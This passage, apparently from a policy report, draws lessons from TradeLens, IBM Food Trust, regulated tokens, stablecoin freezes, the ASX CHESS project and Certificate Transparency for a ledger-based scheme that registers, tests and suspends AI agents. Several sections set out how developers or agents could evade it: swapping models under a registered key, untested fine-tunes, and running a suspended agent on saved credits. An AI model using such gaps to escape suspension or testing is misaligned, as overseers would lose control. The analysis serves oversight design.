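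The scheme should also settle who may clarify the test and when. If the laboratory could announce after a test that passwords in files count as help, it could save or suspend whichever agent it liked. Galaxy Research, which commented on the Strategy dispute, wants prediction markets to fix their criteria when a market opens. The criteria for an AI test can't cover everything in advance, because a capable agent may find a route nobody foresaw. A fair compromise would be to apply new clarifications only to later tests, and to let the panel briefly keep an agent suspended while the panel decides an unforeseen case.

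UMA's challenge window is worth copying. New agents could spend a few weeks listed as "pending", like The DAO's 28-day hold. During that time, a hospital or an independent researcher who thought a score was too low could post a deposit and ask for a second test. A two-hour window would be far too short for this, and the deposit would have to be small enough for a charity to afford.

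## TradeLens, IBM Food Trust and the tracking of physical goods

Companies that track goods on a ledger have to keep each record matched to the right item. A record about a crate of mangoes is useful only while it stays attached to the right crate. Two of the best-known attempts to track goods this way were TradeLens, for shipping containers, and IBM Food Trust, for food. TradeLens lasted less than five years. Food Trust signed up hundreds of companies, but IBM has since stopped selling the software they used to share data on it.

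### What TradeLens recorded

More than 40 organisations can handle the paperwork for a single container shipment, among them truckers, ports, customs offices and banks. *Managing a blockchain-based platform ecosystem for industry-wide adoption* (Jovanovic, Kostić and colleagues, 2022) describes an industry that still relied on fax, email and paper, where small mistakes were expensive. A manager at the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev told the researchers that some customs offices reject a bill of lading, the document that lists a shipment's contents and destination, if it is stamped in blue ink instead of black. The container then sits in port at $150 a day until a new copy arrives by post.

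Maersk, then the world's largest container carrier, announced TradeLens with IBM in January 2018. An IBM post, *TradeLens* (Scott, 2018), listed the project's goals as cheaper shipping, better visibility and less paper. Members reported when a truck collected a container, when the container entered a terminal and when the ship left port. They could also exchange bills of lading and customs documents.

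Very little of this went on the ledger, which was permissioned. For commercially sensitive documents, the ledger held only a hash. The document stayed on one member's computer, and others with a role in that shipment could open it and check it against the hash. TradeLens was therefore mostly an evidence log, although IBM was also working on smart contracts for documents that need several approvals, such as sanitary certificates.

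### Why carriers hesitated to join a rival's platform

Maersk alone could supply data on nearly 20% of the world's container trade, according to an IBM consultant whom Jovanovic and colleagues interviewed. An exporter who used several carriers would still have had to chase the other carriers by email. "Without that network, we don't have a product," said Marvin Erdly, the head of TradeLens. But these carriers competed with Maersk and worried about what it might learn from their data.

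Maersk and IBM made changes to reassure other carriers. Maersk moved its part of the work into a subsidiary, GTD Solution, which had separate staff and systems and was supposed to treat Maersk like any other member. An advisory board of customers discussed data standards and plans for the product. Carriers could run their own computers on the network, each storing a copy of the ledger and helping to approve entries, so that neither founder could rewrite the record alone. The software sent a carrier's customer information only to the computers of companies involved in the same shipments.

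Changes to TradeLens's incentives and governance seem to have helped it attract other carriers. Andrés Garrido, who runs a shipping software start-up, says in PierNext's *The closure of TradeLens* that the large carriers MSC and CMA CGM joined in 2019 after Maersk made these changes. Five of the six largest carriers eventually joined, and by mid-2019 the members carried more than half of the world's container volume, according to ABI Research. Ports, including Rotterdam, also joined.

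Still, GTD Solution belonged to the Maersk group, and the advisory board had no power to bind it. A shipping analyst told Jovanovic and colleagues that there was no easy solution. He said that giving Maersk's rivals vetoes might stall the platform, as he thought had happened to INTTRA, an earlier booking portal founded by seven carriers, but that the rivals would be driven away if Maersk and IBM kept control. CoinGeek's *China, Hong Kong take the lead in blockchain logistics* reports that a competing network, the Global Shipping Business Network (GSBN), gave each of its eight members an equal vote. The German carrier Hapag-Lloyd joined both TradeLens and GSBN.

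Maersk (2022) announced on November 29 that it and IBM would close TradeLens. In Port Technology's *Maersk, IBM scrap TradeLens*, Rotem Hershko of Maersk says that the technology worked, but that "full global industry collaboration" never happened and the business missed its financial targets. Bertrand Chen, chief executive of the competitor GSBN, blamed the partners' fear that Maersk would see their data. In FreightWaves' *Q&A*, an executive at CargoX, another competitor, had similar doubts about a strong carrier running a platform it called neutral.

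Both executives had rival products to sell, and fear of Maersk doesn't explain why so many large carriers joined. Garrido's explanation is more convincing. He says exporters and freight forwarders, the firms that arrange their shipments, never became keen on TradeLens, and that Maersk failed to convince exporters it was worth the extra cost. Distrust may still have contributed, because a platform that carriers are slow to join is worth less to its customers. Maersk could probably have afforded to wait, since it had just reported its sixteenth consecutive quarter of year-on-year earnings growth. Other carriers could keep copies of the ledger, but they did not own the platform and could not stop its owners from closing it.

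### Seven days and 2.2 seconds

IBM's work with Walmart began when Frank Yiannas, then Walmart's head of food safety, bought a packet of sliced mangoes and asked his staff to find out which farm the fruit came from. They called and emailed distributors and suppliers, and took almost seven days to find the answer. After Walmart and IBM built a tracing system on Hyperledger Fabric, software for permissioned ledgers, finding a mango's origin took 2.2 seconds.

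Delays in tracing food are costly. *Food Traceability on Blockchain* (Kamath, 2018) describes how US health officials took almost two weeks in 2006 to trace contaminated spinach to one supplier and one day's production. Meanwhile, shops and restaurants stopped selling any spinach.

The ledger probably accounted for little of the gain in speed. LF Decentralized Trust's *How Walmart brought unprecedented transparency to the food supply chain* reports that, between the two measurements, Walmart agreed on data fields with GS1, the organisation that sets barcode standards. Suppliers then put new labels on their goods and uploaded the data through a website. The seven days included finding the right people and waiting for them to search their files, while the 2.2 seconds covered only a search of records that suppliers had already entered. An ordinary database with the same records could also have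 answered in seconds, and neither case study describes a test of one.

Yiannas would reply that Walmart had tried other tracing systems and that they never spread because, in his view, they were central databases. Companies might enter data in a shared ledger that they would not put in a database belonging to Walmart. This is a reasonable argument for using a ledger to get Walmart's competitors to take part. It explains less well why suppliers joined, because Walmart dictated the choice for some of them. According to IBM, Walmart gave its suppliers of leafy greens a year to join Food Trust in September 2018, and few suppliers can afford to lose Walmart as a customer.

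Walmart's later rules are better evidence of which part of the system the company needed. Since August 2025, it has required every food supplier to send tracing data with each shipment. The table compares the fields Kamath lists for the original pilots with those in Walmart's *Food Traceability KDE Requirements*.

| | Original pilots | Walmart's rules since August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | Lot number | Lot or batch number, and where the supplier assigned it |
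| Order | Purchase order number | Purchase order number |
| Amount | Quantity shipped and unit of measure | Quantities per pallet and case, and weight |
| Date | Pack date | Ship date and the product's date codes |
| How suppliers send it | Upload to a ledger | Electronic shipment notice, by either of two standard methods |

Walmart now requires much the same fields without the ledger. According to its *Food Traceability*, suppliers may use EDI, an older format for exchanging business documents between computers, or EPCIS, a newer standard for recording where goods have been. Barcodes link the supplier's notice to the pallet. Walmart introduced the rules to comply with a US food-tracing law, and it kept to its original date when the government proposed giving companies another 30 months. It can reject shipments with poor data or fine the supplier.

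Food Trust's position in 2026 is less clear. IBM's *Driving value*, written in 2024 or later, says the network has more than 900 partners. But on May 14, 2025, IBM stopped selling its Supply Chain Intelligence Suite, the software that let companies share data through Food Trust, according to Food Logistics' *IBM, iFoodDS Launch New Solution to Address FSMA 204 Food Traceability Rule*. IBM continues to support existing customers until their contracts end or it withdraws the service, so the end of sales did not necessarily shut the network down. Walmart's current instructions don't mention Food Trust or any other ledger, and they don't specify whether the 2018 requirement for leafy greens still applies.

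### False entries and moved labels

Tracing works only if suppliers tell the truth. An exporter can buy cheap mangoes from an orchard that failed an inspection and enter the name of one that passed on the ledger. In 2013, European suppliers passed off horsemeat as beef and lamb in more than 4.5 million processed products, according to figures Kamath cites. The same suppliers could have entered "beef" on a ledger, which is another instance of the oracle problem.

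Walmart's other pilot traced pork in China and let suppliers upload certificates of authenticity, but an inspector could still have certified a pig without seeing it.

A supplier can also attach a true record to the wrong product. Suppose a warehouse worker peels the label off a crate of approved mangoes and sticks it on a crate from the failed orchard. Every entry on the ledger is still true of the approved crate, but a shopper who scans the label is holding a mango from the other one. Pork is even harder to track, because farmers tag a live pig and a slaughterhouse turns it into many packages. Someone has to put the right code on each package, and the pilot used cameras to monitor the process.

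Honest mistakes cause the same trouble. Ed Bonin, who directs Walmart's tracing work, told Healthcare Packaging that the risk is "death by a thousand cuts," meaning many small gaps in the data across a huge system.

Shared records can expose some frauds through simple arithmetic. If an approved farm picks 100 crates of mangoes and a dealer photocopies 40 of its labels for use on other crates, shops will register 140 crates from a harvest of 100. But if the dealer moves 40 of the original labels to other crates and sells the farm's own mangoes unlabelled, the total is still 100 and the count doesn't reveal the fraud.

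Sensors reduce manual data entry. *Walmart to deploy 90 million Wiliot IoT tags by end of 2026* (Inklebarger, 2026) describes battery-free tags that track the temperature of perishable food. A tag can show that a pallet got too warm even if the driver doesn't report it. It can't show where the fruit grew, and it is only as reliable as the person who attached it to the pallet.

### What a signed record adds

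Supporters of ledgers have a good answer to some of this, which is that a ledger can't stop anyone from lying but lets a lie be traced to whoever signed it. The manager at Anheuser-Busch InBev told Jovanovic and colleagues that recipients could change the data his company sent through older systems, and had done so. On TradeLens he could see who had signed an entry and knew that nobody could quietly amend it. If a supplier signs an entry recording a product as beef and a laboratory finds horse, the supplier can't deny what it recorded.

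That should make established companies more careful, because they have contracts and reputations to lose. It matters less to a dealer who can close one company and open another. Somebody also has to discover the lie, which usually takes an inspection or a laboratory test. If someone has moved a label to a different crate, the signatures may not show who did it. The farm, the trucker and the warehouse all signed for a crate with that label, and any of them could have moved it.

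A digitally signed email would tie a supplier to a false statement as well as a ledger entry does. A ledger also makes it hard to backdate or remove an entry. TradeLens gave up part of this advantage by keeping documents off the ledger to protect members' secrets. If a member deleted a document, the hash on the ledger would prove that some document had existed but could not reveal what it said. TradeLens promised to store the hashes indefinitely, but after a platform closes, they can be kept only if someone else takes over the records.

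### Few projects with measured results

Two cases can't establish how often such projects succeed. In 2018 John Burg, Christine Murphy and Jean Paul Pétraud, who worked on aid evaluation, looked for the results of blockchain projects in international development. Through internet searches they documented 43 uses of blockchains, many with impressive promises, such as cutting costs by up to 90%. They found plenty of press releases and white papers but no documented evidence that any project had achieved its promised results. They then contacted several blockchain companies, and none would share data on results.

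The search doesn't prove that the projects failed. Many were young, and a company may have commercial reasons to keep its figures private. But some of these companies were selling transparency, so it is hard to excuse them for withholding their own figures.

Nikhil Vadgama and Paolo Tasca later mapped 271 supply-chain projects up to June 2020, mainly from public sources. They recorded when each project started, which ledger it used and what stage it had reached. These records can separate pilots from working services, but they can't show whether a service traced goods more accurately than the system it replaced.

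The academic case studies have weaknesses too. Jovanovic and colleagues conducted 24 interviews and chose their industry partners from companies already joining TradeLens, so they heard less from those that had refused. In their article, accepted three months before the closure, they call TradeLens a leading platform. Kamath's study was funded by the Blockchain Research Institute, whose paying members include IBM. The figure of 2.2 seconds comes from the companies that built the system.

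Some projects are still growing. The soybean trader Bunge is extending a ledger-based tracing programme to Vietnam, according to FoodBev Media's *Bunge and BKP expand blockchain-enabled soy traceability programme to Vietnam*. Companies that pay to expand a system presumably find it useful, so expansion is better evidence of usefulness than a successful pilot. However, customers may value the publicity more than the accuracy.

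### The registered model and the running one

The example rule identifies an AI agent by a private key, which works like the label on the mango crate. A developer could keep the key but swap in a stronger model after the test, which is like moving the label to a different crate. It could also make a false entry by sending the laboratory a model it never plans to sell.

Registering a hash of the model's files would tie the label to the model more firmly, but someone would still have to compare the hash with the files that are actually running. That requires either access to the computer or hardware that can attest to what it runs. A hash is also too strict for ordinary use, because it changes if a single number in the model does. Developers often train models further on a small set of examples (fine-tuning) or compress them so that they need less computing power. Each version has a new hash,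 so it looks like a new model.

If 50 customers each fine-tune a registered model once a month, they produce 600 versions a year. If a dangerous-capability test takes two days, the laboratory needs 1,200 days to test them all. The scheme could exempt small changes, but a little extra training can be enough to remove a model's safeguards. If the scheme did not require new versions to be registered, the label would cover 600 untested models each year.

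Spot checks cost less, and food inspectors already rely on them. If six of the 600 versions are dangerous and the laboratory tests 30 at random, it has about a 27% chance of finding at least one. That gives little protection to a hospital that an untested version might break into. But it might deter a known company that has signed a statement about each version and would pay a large penalty for a false one, which is why a signed log is useful here, as it is in the food trade.

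Counting is much less useful for detecting fraud with AI models than with goods such as mangoes. A farm that picks 100 crates can't honestly sell 140, but a developer can honestly run one registered agent as ten thousand identical copies, so an unusual number of copies is not a sign of fraud. Hosting companies could report every copy they run, but their reports would not include copies on private computers.

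### A registry that competitors would accept

If one AI developer ran the registry, its rivals would worry, as Maersk's did, about revealing information to a competitor. Registering an agent early would show that a product was on its way, and the test results might expose the agent's weaknesses. Some of TradeLens's precautions would work well here too. The registry could have separate staff, and rival developers could hold copies of the ledger so that its operator could not change an entry unnoticed.

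Storing only hashes suited TradeLens because people read the documents and made the decisions. It would be more difficult under the example rule, because the contract has to compare a score with 60 and can't do that with a hash of the score. The laboratory could post only "pass" or "fail," but then the contract could not apply a new threshold to old results. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a hidden score was below the threshold, but the system would be more complicated and fewer people could check it. An evidence log avoids the problem because an official can read the score in private and sign the decision.

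Ownership matters as much as secrecy. A registry that no developer owns would be easier to trust than one run by a developer's subsidiary with an advisory board. It should not depend on making a profit, since hosting companies would need it even in years when it lost money. A fee on every registered agent could fund it.

Some developers might not join even a neutral registry voluntarily. Walmart got its data by refusing to buy food without it, and governments, hospitals and banks could likewise refuse to buy AI services from unregistered developers. They could start with a common format and an ordinary database, and add a ledger later if developers distrusted whoever kept the database. None of this would influence developers who give their models away, because they have no customers to lose.

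## Compliance rules built into tokens and exchanges

Rules about who may hold or spend tokens are easier to enforce than rules about food, because a token is just an entry on a ledger, while a crate of mangoes can lose its label. Companies that issue investments and digital dollars on ledgers do enforce such rules. The Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) tried a larger project, moving the country's main system for settling share trades to a ledger, but stopped after almost seven years and wrote off about A$250 million.

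### How a restricted token checks a buyer

Securities laws often restrict who may buy an investment. The contract behind an ordinary token usually checks only that the sender has enough tokens. Ethereum's *ERC-3643*, a standard for tokens that represent shares, property and other regulated investments, adds checks on the buyer and on the terms of the offering.

Suppose Anna owns 100 tokens in an office building and wants to sell 60 of them to Ben. The token's contract goes through five steps:

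1. **Freezes.** It confirms that the issuer has not paused all trading or frozen either account.
2. **Balance.** It subtracts any frozen tokens from Anna's total. If the issuer has frozen 30, she has 70 left, which is enough.
3. **Identity.** It finds Ben's account in a registry, which links to a second contract containing signed statements about him, called claims. One firm might have signed that he proved who he is, and another that he is wealthy enough to invest. Ben must have every claim the issuer requires, and each signer must be on the issuer's list of trusted firms.
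4. **Offering rules.** It calls a separate rule contract, which checks limits such as the number of investors in one country or the number of tokens one investor may own.
5. **Transfer.** If Ben's purchase passes every check, the contract moves the 60 tokens and updates the rule contract's counts.

If the limit is 50 investors in Ben's country and he would be the 51st, the sale fails at step 4 and Anna keeps her tokens, so nobody has to find and undo a breach later. But the identity check depends on the firm that signed the claim. If that firm accepted a forged passport, Ben will still pass the check.

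The identity check also covers only the person receiving tokens, at the moment they receive them. If one of Anna's claims lapses after she buys tokens, she can still keep or sell them, but she can't buy more. To stop her from selling, the issuer has to freeze her account.

The standard gives issuers that power and several others. An issuer can appoint people or programs as agents to freeze all or part of an account, pause trading, destroy tokens or move them without the owner's consent. A forced transfer skips the offering rules, but the recipient must still pass the identity check. If Anna loses her private key, an agent can move her tokens to a new account. The DAO's investors needed a hard fork of Ethereum to get their money back, whereas an ERC-3643 issuer could return stolen tokens with one instruction.

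### Freezing digital dollars

Circle's USDC and Tether's USDT are less restricted. People can generally receive either without an identity check, but the issuer can later block an account by signing an instruction that adds its address to a blacklist in the token's contract. The contract then rejects any attempt to send tokens from that address.

Tether uses this power often. In April 2026 it froze $344 million at two addresses after receiving information from the US government, which brought its total freezes to $4.4 billion, according to FXStreet's *Tether aids US law enforcement in freezing $344M in USDT* (2026). EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* counts 4,858 addresses and more than $2.24 billion frozen over a recent 12-month period. It adds that Tether has removed only 3.6% of addresses from its blacklist, and that in 2025 it destroyed more than half of the USDT it had frozen.

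The 3.6% could mean that Tether rarely makes mistakes or that its mistakes are hard to correct. The figure alone doesn't show which, because thieves seldom try to recover the money and innocent owners may not know whom to ask.

A freeze can catch innocent businesses, as happened on March 23, 2026, when Circle blacklisted 16 addresses that belonged to casinos, currency brokers and payment processors. AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* (2026) reports that Circle was following a sealed order from a US civil court and gave the owners no warning. None of the owners was under sanctions, and nobody had identified any of them as a hacker. One address was a smart contract for moving tokens between ledgers, so the freeze also threatened people who had no connection to the lawsuit.

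ForkLog reports that ZachXBT, a well-known investigator of crypto thefts, called Circle's freeze of 16 USDC wallets "perhaps the most incompetent freeze I've seen". Five days later, Circle had reportedly unfrozen five of them (Basu, 2026, *‘Crypto’s Sherlock’ Says Circle Is Undoing USDC Wallet Freeze*). The court order was sealed, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the court had good grounds. The contract did exactly what Circle instructed. The complaint was about the lack of notice and the choice of addresses, which no improvement to the code would fix.

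Within weeks Circle faced the opposite complaint. On April 1 a thief took about $280 million from the trading platform Drift Protocol, and an investor sued Circle for failing to freeze the money. Circle's chief executive answered that the company freezes funds only when a court or the police direct it to (Miller, 2026, *Circle's CEO Justifies USDC Freeze Policy Amid Rising Criticism*). Circle chose this policy, since its terms also let it act at its own discretion against USDC that it suspects of links to crime, according to CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets*. Waiting for a court protects customers from mistaken freezes, but it also gives a thief time to move the money, which can take only minutes.

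The two issuers also differ in what they say they can do after a freeze. Tether can destroy tokens in a thief's account and issue an equal number of new ones to the police, who can return them to the victim. When a warrant in Wisconsin ordered Circle to do this for a county sheriff, Circle said it had no "ability to invalidate and reissue such USDC". State prosecutors accused it of disobeying the court. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reports that several crypto experts doubted Circle's earlier claims that it was technically unable to recover victims' money.

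### Why these rules can be enforced

These controls work because what they govern exists only as a ledger entry, so blocking the entry blocks the thing itself. They also depend on an identifiable company keeping the power to override the contract, so that police and courts know whom to contact when the code produces a bad result.

Circle also gives USDC its value by promising to exchange each token for a dollar. Dissatisfied holders could copy the ledger and remove the blacklist, as Steem's users copied theirs to create Hive, but they would lose that value if Circle refused to pay dollars for tokens on the copy.

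Tornado Cash's pools met only the first condition. The ether in them was on the ledger but had no issuer, so nobody could freeze it. Criminals understand this, which is why Binance's attacker accepted a loss to get out of assets that a company could freeze. Enforcement through tokens is therefore strong only while people want to hold tokens that can be frozen.

### Supervisors who read the ledger

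Financial supervisors could use the same records without freezing anything. *Embedded supervision*, a 2019 working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which the world's central banks own, proposes that supervisors check compliance automatically by reading a market's ledger. Raphael Auer, the BIS economist who wrote it, wants to reduce the work firms now do to collect data, verify it and send it to their supervisors.

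A rule might require a bank to hold $8 of its own capital for every $100 it has lent, and the bank might now report both figures every three months. If its loans and capital were all tokens on a ledger, the supervisor could use software to calculate the ratio every day, and would see if the bank improved its figures just before the reporting date. In the terms used for AI schemes, this is an evidence log, because an official still decides what to do about a bank that falls short.

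Much of the paper is about when a supervisor can trust such data. Auer models a market in which economic incentives, rather than checks by intermediaries, make the records credible. According to Ledger Insights, the paper assumes permissioned ledgers, whose members have contracts with one another. That assumption removes many of the problems of open ledgers, but a bank could still leave loans off the ledger. The daily ratio would then look healthy while the bank lent recklessly elsewhere.

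The BIS later tested a related idea with the central banks of Australia, Malaysia, Singapore and South Korea. *Project Mandala* (2024) describes a system that turns countries' existing rules, such as sanctions lists and limits on capital flows, into computer code. The software checks a payment against the rules and generates a proof of compliance before the money moves, according to Fintech News Singapore. The trial included loans from Singapore to Malaysia.

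Mandala reached the proof-of-concept stage in October 2024, meaning its partners had shown that the parts could work together. The BIS said that the system had "the potential to reduce costs and increase transaction speed", which is a more modest result than a measured saving on real payments. Mandala sensibly has the software apply the rules but leaves banks responsible for interpreting them, so a bank that misunderstands a sanctions list can't blame the program.

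### Seven years of work on CHESS

Since about 1994, ASX has used the CHESS system to settle most Australian share trades, exchanging the buyer's money for the seller's shares and recording the new owner. In January 2016, ASX chose the American company Digital Asset to develop a replacement, and in December 2017 it confirmed that the new system would run on a distributed ledger. ASX wanted better availability, reliability and performance. The design would also allow brokers and other customers to run their own copies of the ledger later.

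The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Assessment of ASX Clearing and Settlement Facilities* gives the original start date as late 2020. ASX then planned for April 2021, and later for April 2023. Brokers and software companies spent heavily to prepare their own systems for these dates.

Justice Markovic (2026), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v ASX Limited (No 2)*, describes how the last launch date slipped. In November 2021, ASX opened a test version that lacked some of the promised features. In December, Digital Asset proposed finishing the full application in November 2022, only five months before the planned launch. ASX rejected that plan, and its steering group rated the project "red", meaning it had serious problems and no working solution.

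On February 9, 2022, ASX's directors asked managers about the red status. The managers replied that the project was on track because the head of Digital Asset had verbally promised to deliver the next test version by early April. The next morning ASX told the market that the project was "progressing well". Nobody outside knew about the red status. Less than seven weeks later, ASX announced that it would probably miss the April 2023 date.

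That September, ASX hired the consulting firm Accenture to review the software. On November 17, ASX published the review, paused the project, and wrote off between A$245 million and A$255 million.

### What the ledger did wrong and what people did wrong

Accenture's *ASX CHESS Replacement Application Delivery Review* (2022) traces the technical problems mainly to delay in processing each change, which had to pass from the application through another layer of software to the ledger and, once accepted, back again. This delay matters most when many trades affect the same record.

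Suppose a broker's account contains 1,000 shares in a company, and the system starts to process a sale of 100 and a purchase of 50 at the same time. Both read the balance as 1,000. The sale finishes first and changes it to 900. The purchase then fails because the balance it read is out of date, and it has to start again. Ordinary databases have this problem too, but changes collide more often when each one takes longer. If a round trip took half a second and 10,000 trades affected one account, handling them one at a time would take about 83 minutes.

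Digital Asset's answer was to process trades in batches. Batches of 100 would cut the time in this example to 50 seconds. But the ledger limited the size of a batch, and if only some batches in a series succeeded, staff might have to repair the records by hand. In tests, settlement runs of more than 100,000 transactions failed because of faulty data or lack of time.

The review's most damaging observation is that ASX was "the central source of truth and final arbiter of outcomes". Consensus is useful to parties who won't accept a single record-keeper, but Australian brokers already had one and would have kept accepting its decisions. Consensus would have made the new system slower and more complex, and the system would have made little use of it.

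Other faults would have sunk a conventional project as well.

| Fault | Kind | Would it have arisen without a ledger? |
|---|---|---|
| Every change made a slow round trip | Technology | Much less |
| Trades that affected the same account collided | Technology | Yes, but less often |
| Nearly all business rules ran on the ledger, whether or not they benefited | Design | No |
| Requirements were inconsistent and sometimes contradictory | Management | Yes |
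| ASX and Digital Asset used separate tools and disagreed about progress | Management | Yes |
| ASX announced good progress while its own reports were red | Management | Yes |

Accenture judged the code to be of high quality, with half as many lines as the old system for similar functions. But only 63% of the planned work had reached ASX for testing, and the repairs would affect about 45% of the functions already delivered. Accenture later became ASX's partner in building the replacement, which is a reason for some caution about its criticism of the earlier design. Still, Digital Asset (2022), which had the most to lose, accepted the findings and stressed the need for consistent requirements and a simpler design.

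The decision to use a ledger at all is the hardest fault to classify. The software behaved as distributed systems usually do, but managers chose it for a task that had an obvious central authority. The failure is therefore good evidence that an organisation should know what it wants from a ledger before it starts, though it only weakly suggests that ledgers can't settle share trades.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the market regulator, sued ASX in August 2024. ASX admitted in June 2026 that its "progressing well" statement had been misleading, and in July Justice Markovic ordered it to pay a penalty of A$20.5 million and A$3 million in costs. ASIC accepted that ASX had not intended to mislead anyone. The penalty was for the statement, not the failed software, so it would have been just as appropriate if the project had used a conventional database.

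In November 2023, ASX chose a conventional product, BaNCS from Tata Consultancy Services, for its second attempt. The first part, which handles clearing (working out what each broker owes before settlement), started on April 20, 2026, at an expected cost of about A$125 million. ASX's *CHESS Batch Settlement* (2026) confirmed the first full settlement cycle two days later. But FX News Group's *ASX confirms Release 1 of CHESS Project ready to provide clearing services* gives 2029 as the target for settlement and the register of owners, so the old system will remain in use for years. Replacing CHESS would evidently have been slow with any technology.

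### A legal duty to include an off switch

Issuers of restricted tokens keep an override by choice, but the EU requires something similar for certain smart contracts. Article 36 of its Data Act, a law on sharing data, applies to companies that sell or deploy smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists the requirements: strong access controls, an archive of the code and transactions, consistency with the agreement, and a safe way to stop or interrupt the contract.

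An ERC-3643 issuer that used such a contract could largely meet the last requirement with its pause function. A contract that nobody can change, like Tornado Cash's pools, could not meet it, but Article 36 would not normally apply to those pools because they don't carry out an agreement to share data.

The European Commission has proposed deleting the article as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. A policy paper from the Frankfurt School (2026), a German business school, supports the deletion and calls the provision unworkable. That objection is reasonable for developers of open ledgers, who may have no one to entrust with the switch, but much less convincing for a company that controls its own contract.

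The deletion of Article 36 had not become law when EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on October 21, 2026. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. EU leaders wanted a deal by the end of the year, and Article 36 stands until one takes effect. If it is repealed, companies will no longer have to include an off switch, but they could still choose to.

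### What a contract could withhold from an AI developer

A suspension under the example rule changes only the agent's registry entry and its compliance token. Both are on the ledger, so these changes would work as reliably as a freeze of USDC. The contract can withhold a credential, a deposit or a payment, but not the model itself, which is not on the ledger.

The credential is the weakest of these. A share sale has to pass through the token's contract, which checks the buyer every time. An agent that browses websites or breaks into a network doesn't pass through the registry's contract, so revoking its token has an effect only where somebody checks for it. Hospitals and banks could make their systems refuse agents without a valid token, and an honest developer whose token was revoked would then lose most of its customers, but this wouldn't stop an agent from attacking a hospital.

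A deposit hurts every developer that has paid one, but it has to be large. Suppose the developer earns $2 million a month from the agent and could keep it running for three months after the suspension, with an even chance that somebody would notice and report it. If D is the deposit, p the chance of losing it, m the monthly profit and t the number of months, running the agent is unprofitable on average only if

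p × D > m × t

With these figures, D must exceed $12 million. At an interest rate of 5%, tying up that much money costs $600,000 a year, even for an honest developer. Large companies could afford this, but many start-ups could not.

The court avoided the problem in the ASX case. Justice Markovic quoted an earlier ruling that penalties should put "a price on contravention that is sufficiently high to deter repetition". She took ASX's size into account and set the penalty at about 2% of its annual turnover. The law allowed up to roughly A$101 million for each breach, and ASX didn't have to deposit any of it in advance. But the penalty came more than four years after the statement. A contract could take a deposit the same day, so a modest deposit backed by the threat of a larger fine would probably deter developers better than either alone.

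Payment for computing could have the most direct effect. The developer would pay into a contract that released money to the hosting company every hour while the registry entry read "active". A suspension would stop the host's income, giving it a financial reason to switch the agent off as well as a promise to do so. This would work well against a small developer that rents all its computers. A developer could avoid it by paying the host through a bank, unless hosts agreed to accept only payments from the contract. The arrangement would hardly affect the largest developers, which own computers or have long contracts with cloud firms.

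Hosts could instead sell computing credits as restricted tokens that only registered developers may receive. A design copied from ERC-3643 could have the same gap that let Anna sell after her claim lapsed. A suspended developer couldn't receive new credits but could still spend old ones, because the contract would check only the host that received them. If the developer had saved three months of credits, its agent could run for three more months. To prevent this, the contract would need to freeze the credits as well as revoke the credential.

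The scheme should freeze the developer's credits and deposit without destroying them, at least until the jurors have heard an appeal. The developer could then get them back if the suspension resulted from a mistake, such as an employee typing 71 instead of 17. The scheme should also protect people who depend on the agent. Circle's freeze in March hit a contract that other people were using, and a suspended agent might similarly be booking appointments for fifty clinics. ERC-3643 allows an issuer to freeze part of an account, and a registry could use the same feature to leave a harmless but disputed agent enough credits for a few days' work while the clinics find a substitute. Even a few days would be too long for an agent that can break into hospital networks, so a named official would have to decide whether an agent was harmless enough to keep running.

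## Certificate Transparency, a public log without tokens or votes

An AI agent's credential matters only where somebody checks for it. Web browsers check a website's credential, called a certificate, whenever they open an encrypted page. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record certificates, relies on that check. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject a certificate that lacks proof that its issuer submitted it to the logs. As on a blockchain, nobody can rewrite old entries undetected. But each log has a single operator, and the system has no tokens, votes or smart contracts.

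### The DigiNotar break-in

A certificate is a signed file that ties a web address to a public key, so that a browser can tell a bank's website from an impostor's. A company called a certificate authority signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the address. Each browser accepts a list of authorities, and almost any of them can issue a certificate for any address, so one careless authority can endanger every website.

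In July 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, began issuing certificates for other people's websites. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) identified at least 531 of them. DigiNotar discovered the break-in that month and thought it had contained the problem by revoking the false certificates it knew about, but it had missed one for Google's websites. For weeks, attackers used that certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. This may have exposed people's messages and passwords.

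DigiNotar had kept its logs on the servers that the intruder controlled, and the investigators found signs of tampering. Suspicious entries were still useful as clues, but their absence didn't prove that nothing had happened, so nobody could rely on any certificate from those servers.

Cloudflare explains that Google caught the false certificate through "pinning", where a browser has a built-in list of the correct keys for particular sites. Such a list is hard to maintain for the whole web. The attack on DigiNotar and others like it led a team at Google to develop Certificate Transparency.

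### A receipt for every certificate

Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, proposed that authorities publish every certificate they issue in logs that anyone can read. The process, which the Certificate Transparency project's website also describes, has five steps:

1. A website's owner asks an authority for a certificate, and the authority checks that the owner controls the address.
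2. The authority sends a draft, called a precertificate, to several logs.
3. Each log returns a signed receipt with a timestamp. The receipt is a promise to add the entry within a fixed time, usually 24 hours in the original design.
4. The authority puts the receipts in the final certificate.
5. The browser checks the receipts when someone visits the site. Chrome and Safari require at least two.

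An intruder like DigiNotar's could still issue a false certificate, but would have to publish it before those browsers accepted it.

### Proving an entry with 30 hashes

A log operator could cheat by issuing a receipt and never adding the entry, or by deleting the entry later. To make such cheating detectable, each log stores its entries in a hash tree. The operator hashes every certificate, then hashes the results in pairs, repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains, and signs the root.

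Take a log with eight certificates. Write h4 for the hash of certificate 4, h34 for the hash of h3 and h4 together, and so on. To prove that certificate 4 is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: h3, h12 and h5678. Anyone with the certificate can calculate h4 and then:

h34 = H(h3, h4)

h1234 = H(h12, h34)

root = H(h1234, h5678)

If the result matches the signed root, the certificate is in the log. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log with n entries needs about log₂(n) hashes. For a billion entries, the proof is 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. With a plain hash chain, proving that the oldest of a billion entries was still there would take about 32 gigabytes of hashes.

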